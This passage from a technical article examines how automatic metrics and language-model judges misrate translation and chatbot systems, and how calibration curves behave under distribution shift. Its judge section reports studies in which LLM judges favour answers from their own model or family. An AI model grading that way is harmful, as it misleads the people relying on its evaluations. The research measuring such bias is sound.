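| ONLINE-Y | −3.792 (7) | 0.868 (6) | −3.479 | +0.313 |
| ONLINE-M | −5.433 (12) | 0.820 (15) | −4.907 | +0.526 |
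| NLLB-Greedy | −6.574 (15) | 0.831 (12) | −4.578 | +1.996 |

NLLB-Greedy had the lowest human average, −6.574. Its XCOMET scores map to −4.578, so XCOMET overrates it by 1.996 points. Lan-BridgeMT had the highest human average, −2.100, but its scores map to −2.920, so XCOMET underrates it by 0.820. These are the largest errors in each direction, so SysDep is 1.996 + 0.820 = 2.816. At an XCOMET score of 0.7, translations by Lan-BridgeMT have an average human rating of −5.2, while those by NLLB-Greedy average −10.2.

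XCOMET still ranks these two systems in the right order because the gap in their human ratings (4.474) is larger than the difference in their EDs, but it shrinks the gap to 1.658. The mapped averages reverse two systems when the worse one's ED exceeds the better one's by more than the human gap between them. This happens to ONLINE-M and NLLB-Greedy, whose EDs differ by 1.470 and whose human averages differ by 1.141. ONLINE-A drops two places even though its own ED is almost zero, because the two systems just below it in the human ranking are less than 0.1 points behind and XCOMET overrates both.

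The metric therefore cannot reverse the order of two systems whose human scores differ by more than SysDep. This guarantee is weak here because only 15 of the 105 pairs of systems differ by more than 2.816 points. XCOMET's raw averages reverse 10 pairs. SysDep describes the worst case, so it helps to report the number of reversed pairs too.

### High correlation doesn't prevent misranking

XCOMET's correlation with human ratings of individual segments was 0.65, which is high for this kind of data. But this correlation mostly reflects how well the metric separates good translations from bad ones, and most of the variation in quality is within each system, so a small offset in scores between systems barely affects it.

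Suppose the human ratings of systems A and B each have a standard deviation of 5 points, and A's average is 0.2 points higher. A metric matches the human ratings except that it scores each of A's outputs 0.25 points too low and each of B's 0.25 points too high. Its correlation with the human ratings is 0.999, but it puts B ahead of A by 0.3 points.

A larger test set wouldn't remove the offset, because only random errors average out. As von Däniken and colleagues recount, Johnny Wei and Robin Jia found in 2021 that human averages are unbiased but noisy, while metric averages have little noise but a lot of bias. Metrics are therefore least trustworthy on the small differences between leading systems, even though they are most precise there.

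### How large is a large SysDep?

The paper's appendix gives SysDep for 43 metrics on three language pairs. The last row below is the gap between the best and worst human averages, computed from the paper's tables.

| Metric | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 2.57 | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| MetricX-23-QE-b | 2.11 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| MetricX-23-QE-c | 2.82 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
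| XCOMET | 2.83 | 1.53 | 2.82 |
| BLEU | 9.02 | 2.06 | 4.23 |
| prismSrc | 11.24 | 2.48 | 4.61 |
| Random-sysname | 9.97 | 2.52 | 4.53 |
| *Range of human averages* | *10.50* | *2.46* | *4.47* |

GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to find errors, did best on Chinese–English, and versions of MetricX-23 did best on the other two pairs. Random-sysname is a deliberately bad baseline that gives each system a fixed score based on its name, plus random noise.

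SysDep is easier to interpret when compared with the range of human averages. If a metric is pure noise, the pooled curve is flat at the overall average, so every system maps to the same rating and SysDep equals the range. Random-sysname and prismSrc are close to that level, and BLEU, an older metric that counts matching words and phrases, isn't far below it. XCOMET's SysDep is 63% of the range on Chinese–English, 62% on Hebrew–English and 27% on English–German. Relative to the differences the metric has to detect, the English–German figure of 2.83 is therefore much better than the Chinese–English one, though it is no better in absolute terms. Von Däniken and colleagues also note that the wider range inflates the English–German values, so they don't average across language pairs.

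The yardstick also points to a problem with reading SysDep as a measure of unfairness. A metric that equals the human rating plus random error, with the same error distribution for every system, favours no system, and its averages rank the systems correctly. But very high metric values are partly due to luck, so the pooled curve pulls them back towards the overall average. If error makes up a third of the variance of the metric values and the curve is a straight line, its slope is 2/3. Two systems with human averages of −2 and −6 then map to −2.67 and −5.33. The better system looks underrated by 0.67 and the worse one overrated by the same amount, so SysDep is 1.33.

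XCOMET's results have this pattern, with negative EDs for the two best systems and large positive ones for the three worst. Some of its SysDep is probably noise in the metric. But noise alone can't explain why NLLB-Greedy beats ONLINE-M, because noise that is equal across systems leaves the order of their averages unchanged.

Von Däniken and colleagues used a control to check for sampling error. They randomly split one system's ratings in half ten times, which gave 20 imitation "systems" that differ only by chance, and computed SysDep across them. They repeated this for each real system and kept the largest value. For XCOMET on Chinese–English, this value was 0.68, far below the 2.82 measured between real systems. On Chinese–English and Hebrew–English, every metric's control value was below the lowest real SysDep of any metric. On English–German, which had only 460 rated segments, several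 metrics failed the test. GEMBA-MQM, for example, had a SysDep of 2.57 between systems but up to 2.89 within one.

The control is fairly strict, since each half has only half the data. It shows that the deviations on two language pairs are not due to which segments the experts happened to rate. But it can't separate favouritism from the pull towards the average, because two halves of the same system's output don't differ in quality.

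### An average that should be zero

Isotonic regression replaces the human ratings on each step of the curve with their average, so the mapped ratings and the human ratings have the same total over the data used to fit it. Each of the fifteen systems contributed the same number of rated segments, so their EDs should average zero, but the published EDs for XCOMET on Chinese–English average +0.38.

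The likely cause is that the human averages come from the 1,177 rated segments, while the mapped averages come from all 1,976. If XCOMET gave higher scores on the 799 unrated segments, perhaps because they were easier to translate, every system's mapped average would rise while its human average stayed the same. To produce a shift of 0.38, the unrated segments would have to map to ratings about 0.95 points higher than the rated ones, which is plausible.

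The other language pairs fit this explanation reasonably well. XCOMET's EDs average −0.07 on English–German, where experts rated 83% of the segments, and +0.18 on Hebrew–English, where they rated 43%. The published code also averages many resampled curves and drops metric values outside the fitted range, but neither step should matter much with over 17,000 pooled pairs.

A shift that is the same for all systems does not change SysDep. Subtracting 0.38 from every ED leaves NLLB-Greedy overrated by 1.61 and Lan-BridgeMT underrated by 1.20, but the difference between them stays the same. If the unrated segments were easier for some systems than for others, SysDep would be wrong too. Computing both averages on only the rated segments avoids the problem.

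### A signed gap, measured from a moving line

von Däniken and colleagues describe ED as analogous to expected calibration error. The closer match is the signed mean gap, because positive and negative errors cancel in both. If a metric overrates a system by 1 point on half its outputs and underrates it by 1 point on the rest, the ED is 0. The true counterpart of ECE would be

$$E\,\bigl|f_G(m_k)-f_k(m_k)\bigr|$$

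which is 1 in this case. As with probabilities, the absolute value of the signed figure can never exceed this one.

The signed version is the right choice for ranking systems by average quality, and it is easier to estimate because it doesn't require a curve for each system. It is not enough when the metric is used on single outputs, for example to decide which translations need an editor. It can also mislead a user who has a different mix of inputs, as an ECE of zero did for the system that answered history and arithmetic questions.

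The pooled curve also depends on which systems are in the pool, whereas the diagonal used in ordinary calibration is fixed. Suppose a metric gives systems A and B the same distribution of values, but people rate A's outputs 1 point higher at every value. With only these two in the pool, the pooled curve runs halfway between theirs, so A's ED is −0.5 and B's is +0.5. Adding two more systems that behave like B moves the pooled curve closer to B's, and the EDs become −0.75 and +0.25, even though neither A nor the metric has changed.

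SysDep is still 1 in this example, so differences between EDs are safer to compare across studies than the EDs themselves. But with a fixed curve, adding systems can only widen the range of EDs or leave it unchanged. A SysDep from five systems will therefore tend to look better than one from fifteen, and neither accounts for systems outside the pool.

### Language-model judges and their relatives

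GEMBA-MQM relies on GPT-4, which was also one of the WMT23 translation systems (GPT4-5shot). Under GEMBA-MQM, GPT4-5shot's ED is higher than that of the system people rated closest to it by 0.43, 0.46 and 0.47 points in the three language pairs. Under XCOMET, the differences are 0.33, 0.08 and −0.17. These results hint that GPT-4 may be lenient with its own translations, but they cover only one system on three test sets, and the English–German figures are noisy.

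Such leniency is hard to test for, because when a judge prefers its own outputs, those outputs may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility for stronger models in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show how far leniency can distort a result in *Who Judges Matters*. Judges from four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers to 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgments in all, and no model judged its own answers.

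With the answers held fixed and only the judge changed, the Qwen and Yi judges both favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from judges in the other three families. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the other families' judges. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its average support for other families' answers instead suggests a bias of 16 points for Qwen (62.0% against 46.0%) and none for Yi (49.7% against 50.1%), because Qwen's answers were better.

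Judges may prefer text from their own family partly because it is more familiar. Such text was about twice as predictable to them per token, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

Their main measurement compares judges with each other. Comparing a judge with people, as ED does, requires human ratings of the same outputs. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected them for 5,364 answers by nine models, with three trained raters for each, and had the same nine models act as judges. They then fitted a regression of the form

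$$\text{judge's rating}=\delta+\beta\cdot\text{human rating}+\gamma\cdot[\text{own answer}]+\lambda\cdot[\text{same family}]$$

The brackets are 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise, so γ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers over others that people rated equally good. (The full version also adjusts for the quality being rated, such as completeness.)

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges favoured answers from their own model families. Two older Claude models had almost no self-bias, Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers, and the Llama and Mistral judges had no family bias. The effects were around 0.02, which is about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.

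*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats self-preference as a deviation that can go in either direction. Some published estimates of it may be far too high. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in the usual experimental design and reports that correcting for it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

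### Recent judges against 4,000 human votes

The most informative recent data come from *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), a preregistered study published in November. Five judges re-judged 4,000 comparisons of answers from nine 2025 systems. The comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The table gives each judge's average score for a provider's systems minus the users' average, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Each difference is based on 870 to 2,163 comparisons. Providers are ordered by the position of their best system in the users' ranking. The last column gives Kendall's rank correlation between each judge's ranking of the nine systems and the users'.

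| Judge | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.081 | −0.019 | −0.190 | −0.159 | +0.101 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.091 | +0.002 | −0.169 | −0.154 | +0.072 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.032 | −0.066 | −0.104 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.145 | −0.125 | +0.245 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.155 | +0.125 | −0.062 | −0.105 | −0.110 | 0.89 |

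These gaps are much like EDs for whole providers, but they need no mapping because judge and user ratings are on the same scale. All five judges misrate some providers by at least 10 percentage points. Self-preference explains only part of this. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favour their own provider, but Haiku underrates Anthropic's systems, and Luna's strongest bias favours a competitor.

The size of a judge's gaps is a poor guide to how closely its ranking matches the users'. Flash-Lite's gaps run from −0.110 to +0.155, about as wide a range as Sonnet's, but its ranking is much closer to the users' because it mostly exaggerates differences that users also saw. Users put a Google system first, OpenAI systems second and third, and Anthropic's three systems last, but Opus and Sonnet move Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth. Even an unbiased judge can be expected to exaggerate somewhat,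 because a single user's vote is noisy and noise pulls win rates towards 50%.

Han and Kim also tested whether more verdicts would help, using 23 pairs of systems between which users had a clear preference. After 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably agreed with users on 22 of the pairs. Even with up to 100 verdicts, Sonnet failed to do so on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its results may not be typical of the model. These failures show the fixed offset from the earlier example in real data. A human-labelled sample would reveal the offset and can also be used to correct the judge.

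Smaller studies suggest the same, with less certainty. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, compared a GPT-5 judge with human raters on 54 pieces of work from each of three tasks. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge overrated work done with GPT models by 0.33 and work done with Claude models by 0.15, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). In marketing, the *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that different judges preferred different models, and that their rankings typically had a correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels.

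A judge can also overrate one version of a model more than another. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, tested a university helpdesk bot on 43 questions, using a small Llama model either compressed to save money or at full precision. On a scale from 0 to 2, people gave the compressed version 1.24 for correctness and the full version 1.43. The GPT-5.4 judge gave them 1.44 and about 1.48, which shrank the gap from 0.19 to about 0.04. The two versions also ran on different services, so compression may not be the only cause of the difference in quality. GPT-5.4 ranked its own answers first among seven models. Two outside judges also ranked GPT-5.4's answers first, and Farinas and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out self-preference with so few questions.

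### When the human raters disagree

ED treats the average human rating as the truth, although raters often disagree. The three raters in the study by Farinas and colleagues were unusually consistent. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.89 on whether an answer was supported by the bot's documents and 0.69 on whether it was correct. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two raters agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons, for a kappa (a similar measure) of 0.48. Morabito and colleagues found that the correlation between raters was 0.39 for how well an image matched a target and 0.23 for funny acronyms.

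Alpha can also be low because nearly all the outputs are good. The raters in *Play Favorites* had an average alpha of only 0.28, yet all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. When almost every answer deserves top marks, raters would often agree by chance, and alpha discounts that agreement.

Random disagreement doesn't bias ED, because it averages out over many outputs, but it does widen the margin of error. It is a bigger problem for a regression that uses human ratings to adjust for quality, like that of Spiliopoulou and colleagues. Noisy ratings make the adjustment too weak, so a judge whose own answers are better can appear biased towards them. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that rater variability can inflate their estimates. They checked this by replacing the human ratings with those of judges from unrelated families, and got similar results.

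Noise also makes it hard to tell when judges share a mistake. Han and Kim found that Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the user on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. With only one vote per comparison, there is no way to know whether the three judges share a bias or the user cast an odd vote. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which users agreed with a unanimous panel of twelve judges only 60.6% of the time.

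Errors that differ by system are worse, because ED counts them as errors in the metric. If a strict rater handles most of one system's outputs and a lenient rater handles another's, the metric will seem to overrate the first system and underrate the second. Having every rater cover all the systems prevents this. Raters also need to be blind to which system they are rating. In the main experiment by Morabito and colleagues, 162 people each worked with one of six models after reading a description that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. Before they started, those with a flattering description rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and those with a modest one at 4.79. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close, even though the descriptions did not affect the quality of the work.

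## Moving a calibration curve to a new domain: what must stay the same

Human labels are expensive, so people who fit a calibration curve usually want to use it more than once. Suppose a company fits a curve on 1,000 labelled answers from its helpdesk bot in March. In June it has new questions, answers and scores, but nobody has checked which answers are right. The March cases are the *source domain*, with distribution P, and the June cases are the *target domain*, with distribution Q. The March curve is correct for June only if answers with the same score are right equally often in both months:

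$$E_Q[Y \mid S=s]=E_P[Y \mid S=s]\quad\text{for every score } s$$

The company can't check this without June labels, so it has to reason from what it knows about how June differs from March.

### Three kinds of shift

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs X changes, but the chance of each outcome given the full input stays the same: P(X) ≠ Q(X), while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). For example, customers ask more about refunds in June than in March, but the bot is just as likely to answer any particular question correctly.

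Under *label shift*, the frequency of the outcomes changes (P(Y) ≠ Q(Y)), but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same (P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y)). In winter, the share of a clinic's patients who have flu might rise from 5% to 20%, while the symptoms of patients with flu and of patients without it stay the same as in summer.

Under *conditional shift*, the chance of an outcome given the same input changes. If a website broadens its definition of a toxic comment, raters will reject comments that they would have accepted before.

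Label shift also changes the chance of an outcome given the input. For example, a feverish patient is more likely to have flu in winter. But Bayes' rule gives the size of that change once the outcome's new frequency is known, so one can correct for it. No such rule exists for conditional shift in general. Many papers call label shift "prior probability shift" and conditional shift "concept shift".

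### Covariate shift can change the curve

One might expect covariate shift to leave the calibration curve alone, since the relation between input and outcome is fixed. But the curve depends on the score, and many different inputs can have the same score. If q(x) is the chance of a positive outcome for input x, the curve is

$$c(s)=E[q(X)\mid S=s]$$

The calibration curve's value at score s is the share of right answers among all inputs with that score, so it depends on how common each kind of input is. A system that gives 0.6 to every history answer (90% right) and every arithmetic answer (30% right) is calibrated on an equal mix of the two. If the mix changes to 20% history and 80% arithmetic, the share of right answers falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The score is now 0.18 too high, even though the system's accuracy in each subject hasn't changed.

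Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) show in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, the calibration curve stays the same if and only if the average of q(X) among inputs with each score is the same in both domains. This can hold even when the inputs change a lot. In their example, the inputs are normally distributed around −0.5 in the source and around 0.5 in the target. The score is 1 − 0.25x² and the true chance q(x) is 1 − 0.5|x|, for x between −2 and 2. The inputs 1 and −1 both have a score of 0.75 and a true chance of 0.5, so it doesn't matter which is more common. The score of 0.75 is therefore 0.25 too high in both domains, and the same recalibration map corrects it in both.

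A calibration curve that stays correct under one covariate shift may fail under another. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) gives the condition for a curve to stay correct under every covariate shift whose target has only inputs that occur in the source. The score must contain everything in the input that helps predict the outcome, so that c(S) = q(X). Statisticians call such a score *sufficient*. The proof uses targets that consist of just one part of the source, such as the arithmetic questions. If the curve gives the right average for every possible part, it must be right for each input. In the earlier split of the Brier score, a sufficient score has no missed information. Few real scores are sufficient.

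Reducing a sufficient score to pass or fail makes it insufficient. In another of Tasche's examples, 30% of source cases are positive. Source inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 1.5 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones. The target inputs centre on 2.5. The input itself is a sufficient score, and averaging q(X) over the target gives the true share of positives, about 76%. If we record only whether the input is above 0.75, and apply the source's share of positives in each group to the target, the estimate is about 56%. This is too low because most source cases above the cut-off are not far above it and many are negative, while target cases tend to be much higher.

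*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) similarly describes a classifier, trained on synthetic data, that is still miscalibrated on the target domain after being calibrated on the source domain. A model able to learn the true relationship between inputs and labels would have been calibrated on both.

### Calibration within groups

If the curve fails because different kinds of input share a score, it makes sense to calibrate the scores within each kind. *Multicalibration* requires this for a whole family of groups at once, which may overlap. Let h(X) be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The scores are multicalibrated if, for every h in the family H and every score s,

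$$E_P[h(X)(Y-S)\mid S=s]=0$$

The family can also include functions with values other than 0 and 1. This is useful because a covariate shift amounts to giving each source input x a weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), the *density ratio*. The average error at score s in the target is

$$E_Q[Y-S\mid S=s]=\frac{E_P[w(X)(Y-S)\mid S=s]}{E_P[w(X)\mid S=s]}$$

If w belongs to H, the numerator is zero and the scores stay calibrated. A system that assigns 0.9 to history answers and 0.3 to arithmetic answers is therefore calibrated for any mix of the two subjects. It can still become miscalibrated if the mix changes within a subject, for example if long division becomes more common, unless H includes that group too.

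According to *Multi-CATE* (2024), Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 for work on algorithmic fairness. In 2022, Kim and colleagues used it to estimate average outcomes in targets unseen when the model was built, a property they called *universal adaptability*. *HappyMap* (2023) explains that such an estimate is competitive with the best reweighting function in the chosen family, and reliable if the true density ratio is in the family. For an overall average, it is enough to have multi-accuracy, a weaker condition that requires the errors in each group to average zero overall but not at each score. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites evidence that multicalibrated predictors do as well as standard reweighting, and often better.

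Multicalibration is still a partial answer, because someone has to choose the family of groups, and small groups need many labels. It also offers little protection against conditional shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the idea to groups defined by inputs and outcomes together, and shows that this is equivalent to finding a predictor whose relation to the outcome is the same in every domain. Such a predictor may not exist. For example, if each input becomes twice as likely to be positive, the calibration curve doubles at every score, so no score above zero can be calibrated both before and after the change.

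### Calibrate-Extrapolate

Often the aim is just to estimate an average outcome in the target, such as the share of answers that are right. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, describe a general procedure for this:

1. Run the classifier on the whole source dataset and record the distribution of its scores.
2. Choose a sample to label, with extra cases from rare score ranges.
3. Label the sample and fit a calibration curve.
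4. Combine the curve with the score distribution from step 1.
5. Run the classifier on the target dataset and record its score distribution.
6. Assume that one property of the source also holds in the target, and work out the rest.

Step 4 gives the joint distribution of scores and outcomes. If 10% of cases have a score of 0.8 and the curve at 0.8 is 0.7, then 7% of all cases are positives with that score and 3% are negatives with it. We can also describe the same joint distribution by the share of positives and two *class-conditional densities*, the distributions of scores among positive cases and among negative cases.

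This leaves two main choices in step 6. If the curve stays the same, the estimated share of positives is the average of c(S) over the target's scores. If the class-conditional densities stay the same, the target's score distribution must be a mixture of the two, and the estimate is the share of positives that makes the mixture best match that distribution. The match is often measured by the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

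The densities should come from step 4, not directly from the labelled sample. Labelling extra cases from one score range doesn't distort the curve, because the curve is estimated separately at each score, but it does distort the densities. If high scores are rare and the sample includes extra high-scoring cases, positive cases will seem to have high scores more often than they really do.

Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. A score is a function of the input, so if flu patients have the same distribution of symptoms as before, they also have the same distribution of scores. Covariate shift, however, can change the calibration curve. Tasche therefore calls covariate shift fragile and label shift robust.

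### One judge, two answers

Suppose a language-model judge passes 90% of right answers (its *sensitivity*) and fails 70% of wrong ones (its *specificity*). On the source data, half the answers are right, so the judge passes 60% of all answers. There, 75% of the answers it passes and 12.5% of those it fails are right. On the target data, it passes 80% of answers.

If the curve stays the same, the share of right answers is

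$$0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.125=0.625$$

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the share θ must satisfy 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.8, so θ = 0.833. The table shows what each assumption implies for 100 answers.

| | Source | Target, same curve | Target, same sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed and right | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| Passed but wrong | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Failed but right | 5 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
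| Failed and wrong | 35 | 17.5 | 11.7 |
| **Right in total** | **50** | **62.5** | **83.3** |

The estimates differ by 21 points, and a larger target dataset wouldn't bring them closer. A 20-point change in the pass rate changes the estimate by 12.5 points if the curve stays the same, and by 33.3 points if sensitivity and specificity do. A stable curve keeps the estimate between 12.5%, when the judge fails everything, and 75%, when it passes everything. The estimate based on stable sensitivity and specificity reaches 0% when the pass rate falls to 30%, and 100% when it rises to 90%. If the pass rate is outside 30% to 90% by more than sampling noise can explain, sensitivity or specificity must have changed.

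### Simulations and a year of toxic comments

Wu and Resnick tested both assumptions on simulated data, with 20,000 cases in each domain and labels for up to 2,000 source cases. In two simulations, the class-conditional densities stayed the same while the share of positives rose from 20% to 60%. In the other two, the calibration curve stayed the same and the score distribution changed.

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True share of positives | Estimate if densities stay the same | Estimate if curve stays the same |
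|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Densities | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gives a good estimate under the right assumption, but under the wrong one it is off by 36 to 65 points, compared with 3 to 7 for the strong classifier. The 98.0% comes from a classifier whose curve is nearly flat, rising from about 27% at the lowest score to 38% at the highest. Positives and negatives therefore have almost the same scores, so only an extreme mixture of the two comes close to reproducing the large change in the score distribution.

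The 23.9% estimate may somewhat overstate the error. The score distributions that Wu and Resnick describe for that classifier would give about 33%, so the classifier they simulated was probably weaker than described. Even 33% would be far below the true 60%.

They then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022 on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, using scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Crowdworkers had labelled between 1,144 and 1,162 comments per platform from August 2021, with five workers per comment. The resulting calibration curves were below the diagonal on all three platforms, so treating the raw scores as probabilities gave estimates that were much too high.

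The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did. In late 2022, Twitter/X was estimated to be more toxic than Reddit if the calibration curve was assumed to have stayed the same, but less toxic if the class-conditional densities were. Wu and Resnick estimated that, on average, 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit.

In May 2022, an update to Perspective API gave many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick fitted a separate curve for the new version, using the same labelled comments. At the changeover, the estimates based on a stable curve hardly moved, while those based on stable densities dropped sharply. Toxicity is unlikely to have fallen on all three platforms that week, so Wu and Resnick count this in favour of the stable curve. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because keeping the curve shrinks every change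 in the estimates, real or not, and even repeating the 2021 average every week, regardless of the scores, would have passed this test.

### What the Rogan–Gladen correction covers

The estimate of 83.3% in the judge example comes from a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. If p̂ is the judge's pass rate on the test data, and q̂₁ and q̂₀ are its sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled calibration data, the corrected share of right answers is

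$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0)}$$

The judge must be better than chance, which means q̂₀ + q̂₁ must be above 1. If the sum is only slightly above 1, the estimate is very unstable. With a sum of 1.1, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the estimate by 10 percentage points.

The confidence interval takes account of sampling error in all three rates:

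$$\tilde\theta+d\pm\frac{z}{J}\sqrt{V+(1-\tilde\theta)^2V_0+\tilde\theta^2V_1}$$

Here V, V₁ and V₀ are the sampling variances of the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Each equals r(1 − r)/k for a rate r based on k answers: all the test answers for the pass rate, the right calibration answers for sensitivity, and the wrong ones for specificity. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. All three rates include a small-sample adjustment. One adds one success and one failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, and z²/2 (about 1.9) of each to those behind the pass rate. The corrected share θ̃ uses the adjusted rates, and d is a small shift of the centre:

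$$d=2z^2\bigl(\tilde\theta V_1-(1-\tilde\theta)V_0\bigr)$$

For the judge in the example, with 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the interval runs from 75% to 94%. It excludes the 62.5% implied by a stable curve because it accounts only for sampling error and assumes that sensitivity and specificity are stable.

Lee and colleagues say that their estimator "remains unbiased under distribution shift", in contrast to existing approaches. Their comparison covers five estimators. Applied to the judge example, these give five different answers:

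| Estimator | What must stay the same | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | Nothing, but the judge's two kinds of error must cancel | 80% |
| Calibration labels alone | Share of right answers | 50% |
| Pass rate plus average human-minus-judge difference | That average difference | 70% |
| Calibration curve | Share of right answers among passed and among failed ones | 62.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 83.3% |

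The third estimator assumes that the signed mean gap stays the same in the new domain. *Prediction-powered inference*, a popular way of combining a few human labels with many automatic ones, uses this estimator.

To test the estimators, Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Half the test answers were correct, while the share of correct answers in the calibration data varied from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but this result was nearly guaranteed because the simulation kept sensitivity and specificity fixed. If it had kept the calibration curve fixed instead, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would have been biased, as the other density-based method was in Wu and Resnick's simulations. The claim therefore holds for any shift that leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, including label shift.

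Sensitivity and specificity depend on the answers being judged as well as on the judge and prompt. The assumption can therefore fail even when both datasets share a judge and prompt, which Lee and colleagues defend it by saying is normal. Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct answers. It catches 95% of obvious errors and 45% of subtle ones, which gives a specificity of 70% when the two kinds of error are equally common. A newer system makes only subtle errors, and 60% of its answers are right. The judge passes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 76% of them, and the correction turns this into 77%, which is 17 points too high. Better systems may well make fewer obvious errors, so this could easily happen when someone reuses old calibration data for a new model.

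In an appendix, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or type of prompt could change the judge's error rates. They suggest estimating the rates separately for different groups, for example short and long responses, and combining the results. This is the same remedy as multicalibration and has the same limit.

Even within the same domain, the correction is exactly unbiased only if the true sensitivity and specificity are known. If both equal q and the calibration data contain m answers, half of them right, the correction has a smaller bias than the raw pass rate once m exceeds roughly 2q/(2q − 1)². This threshold is about 3 answers for q = 0.9 and 30 for q = 0.6, though the approximation is rough for such small samples.

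Lower bias doesn't always give a better ranking, because the correction adds noise. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the users' ranking of six older models on Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the comparisons as calibration data. The correction raised the share of random splits that gave exactly the right ranking from 0% to 37% for the judge Gemini-3-Flash and from 7% to 40% for Claude-Haiku-4.5. For GPT-4.1, it lowered the share from 86% to 46%, but when 40% of the comparisons were used for calibration, it raised the share from 61% to 75%. Calibration and test data were random parts of the same dataset, so these results show how well the correction works without any shift.

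### Reweighting for covariate shift

If P(Y | X) stays the same and the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is known, one can calculate the target's curve from source labels. Under covariate shift, Q(x, y) = Q(x)P(y | x) = w(x)P(x, y), so any average over the target equals a weighted average over the source. For the curve, this gives

$$c_Q(s)=\frac{E_P[w(X)\,Y\mid S=s]}{E_P[w(X)\mid S=s]}$$

In the example with history and arithmetic, the weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for history and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for arithmetic. The weighted share of right answers is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.42, the correct value. The same *importance weights* can be used to compute binned ECE or fit a recalibration map.

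The method has three conditions:

- The chance of each outcome given the full input must be the same in both domains.
- Every kind of input in the target must also occur in the source. No weight can make up for arithmetic questions if the source has none.
- The weights must be known, or one must be able to estimate them well.

One usually estimates the weights by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability d of coming from the target, the weight is d/(1 − d). This method needs no outcomes from the target. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that weighted binning gives approximately calibrated scores if the weights are known and well behaved, and that the error also approaches zero as the sample grows if the weights are estimated well. It calls the problem "hopeless" if the weights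 are unknown and can be arbitrarily extreme.

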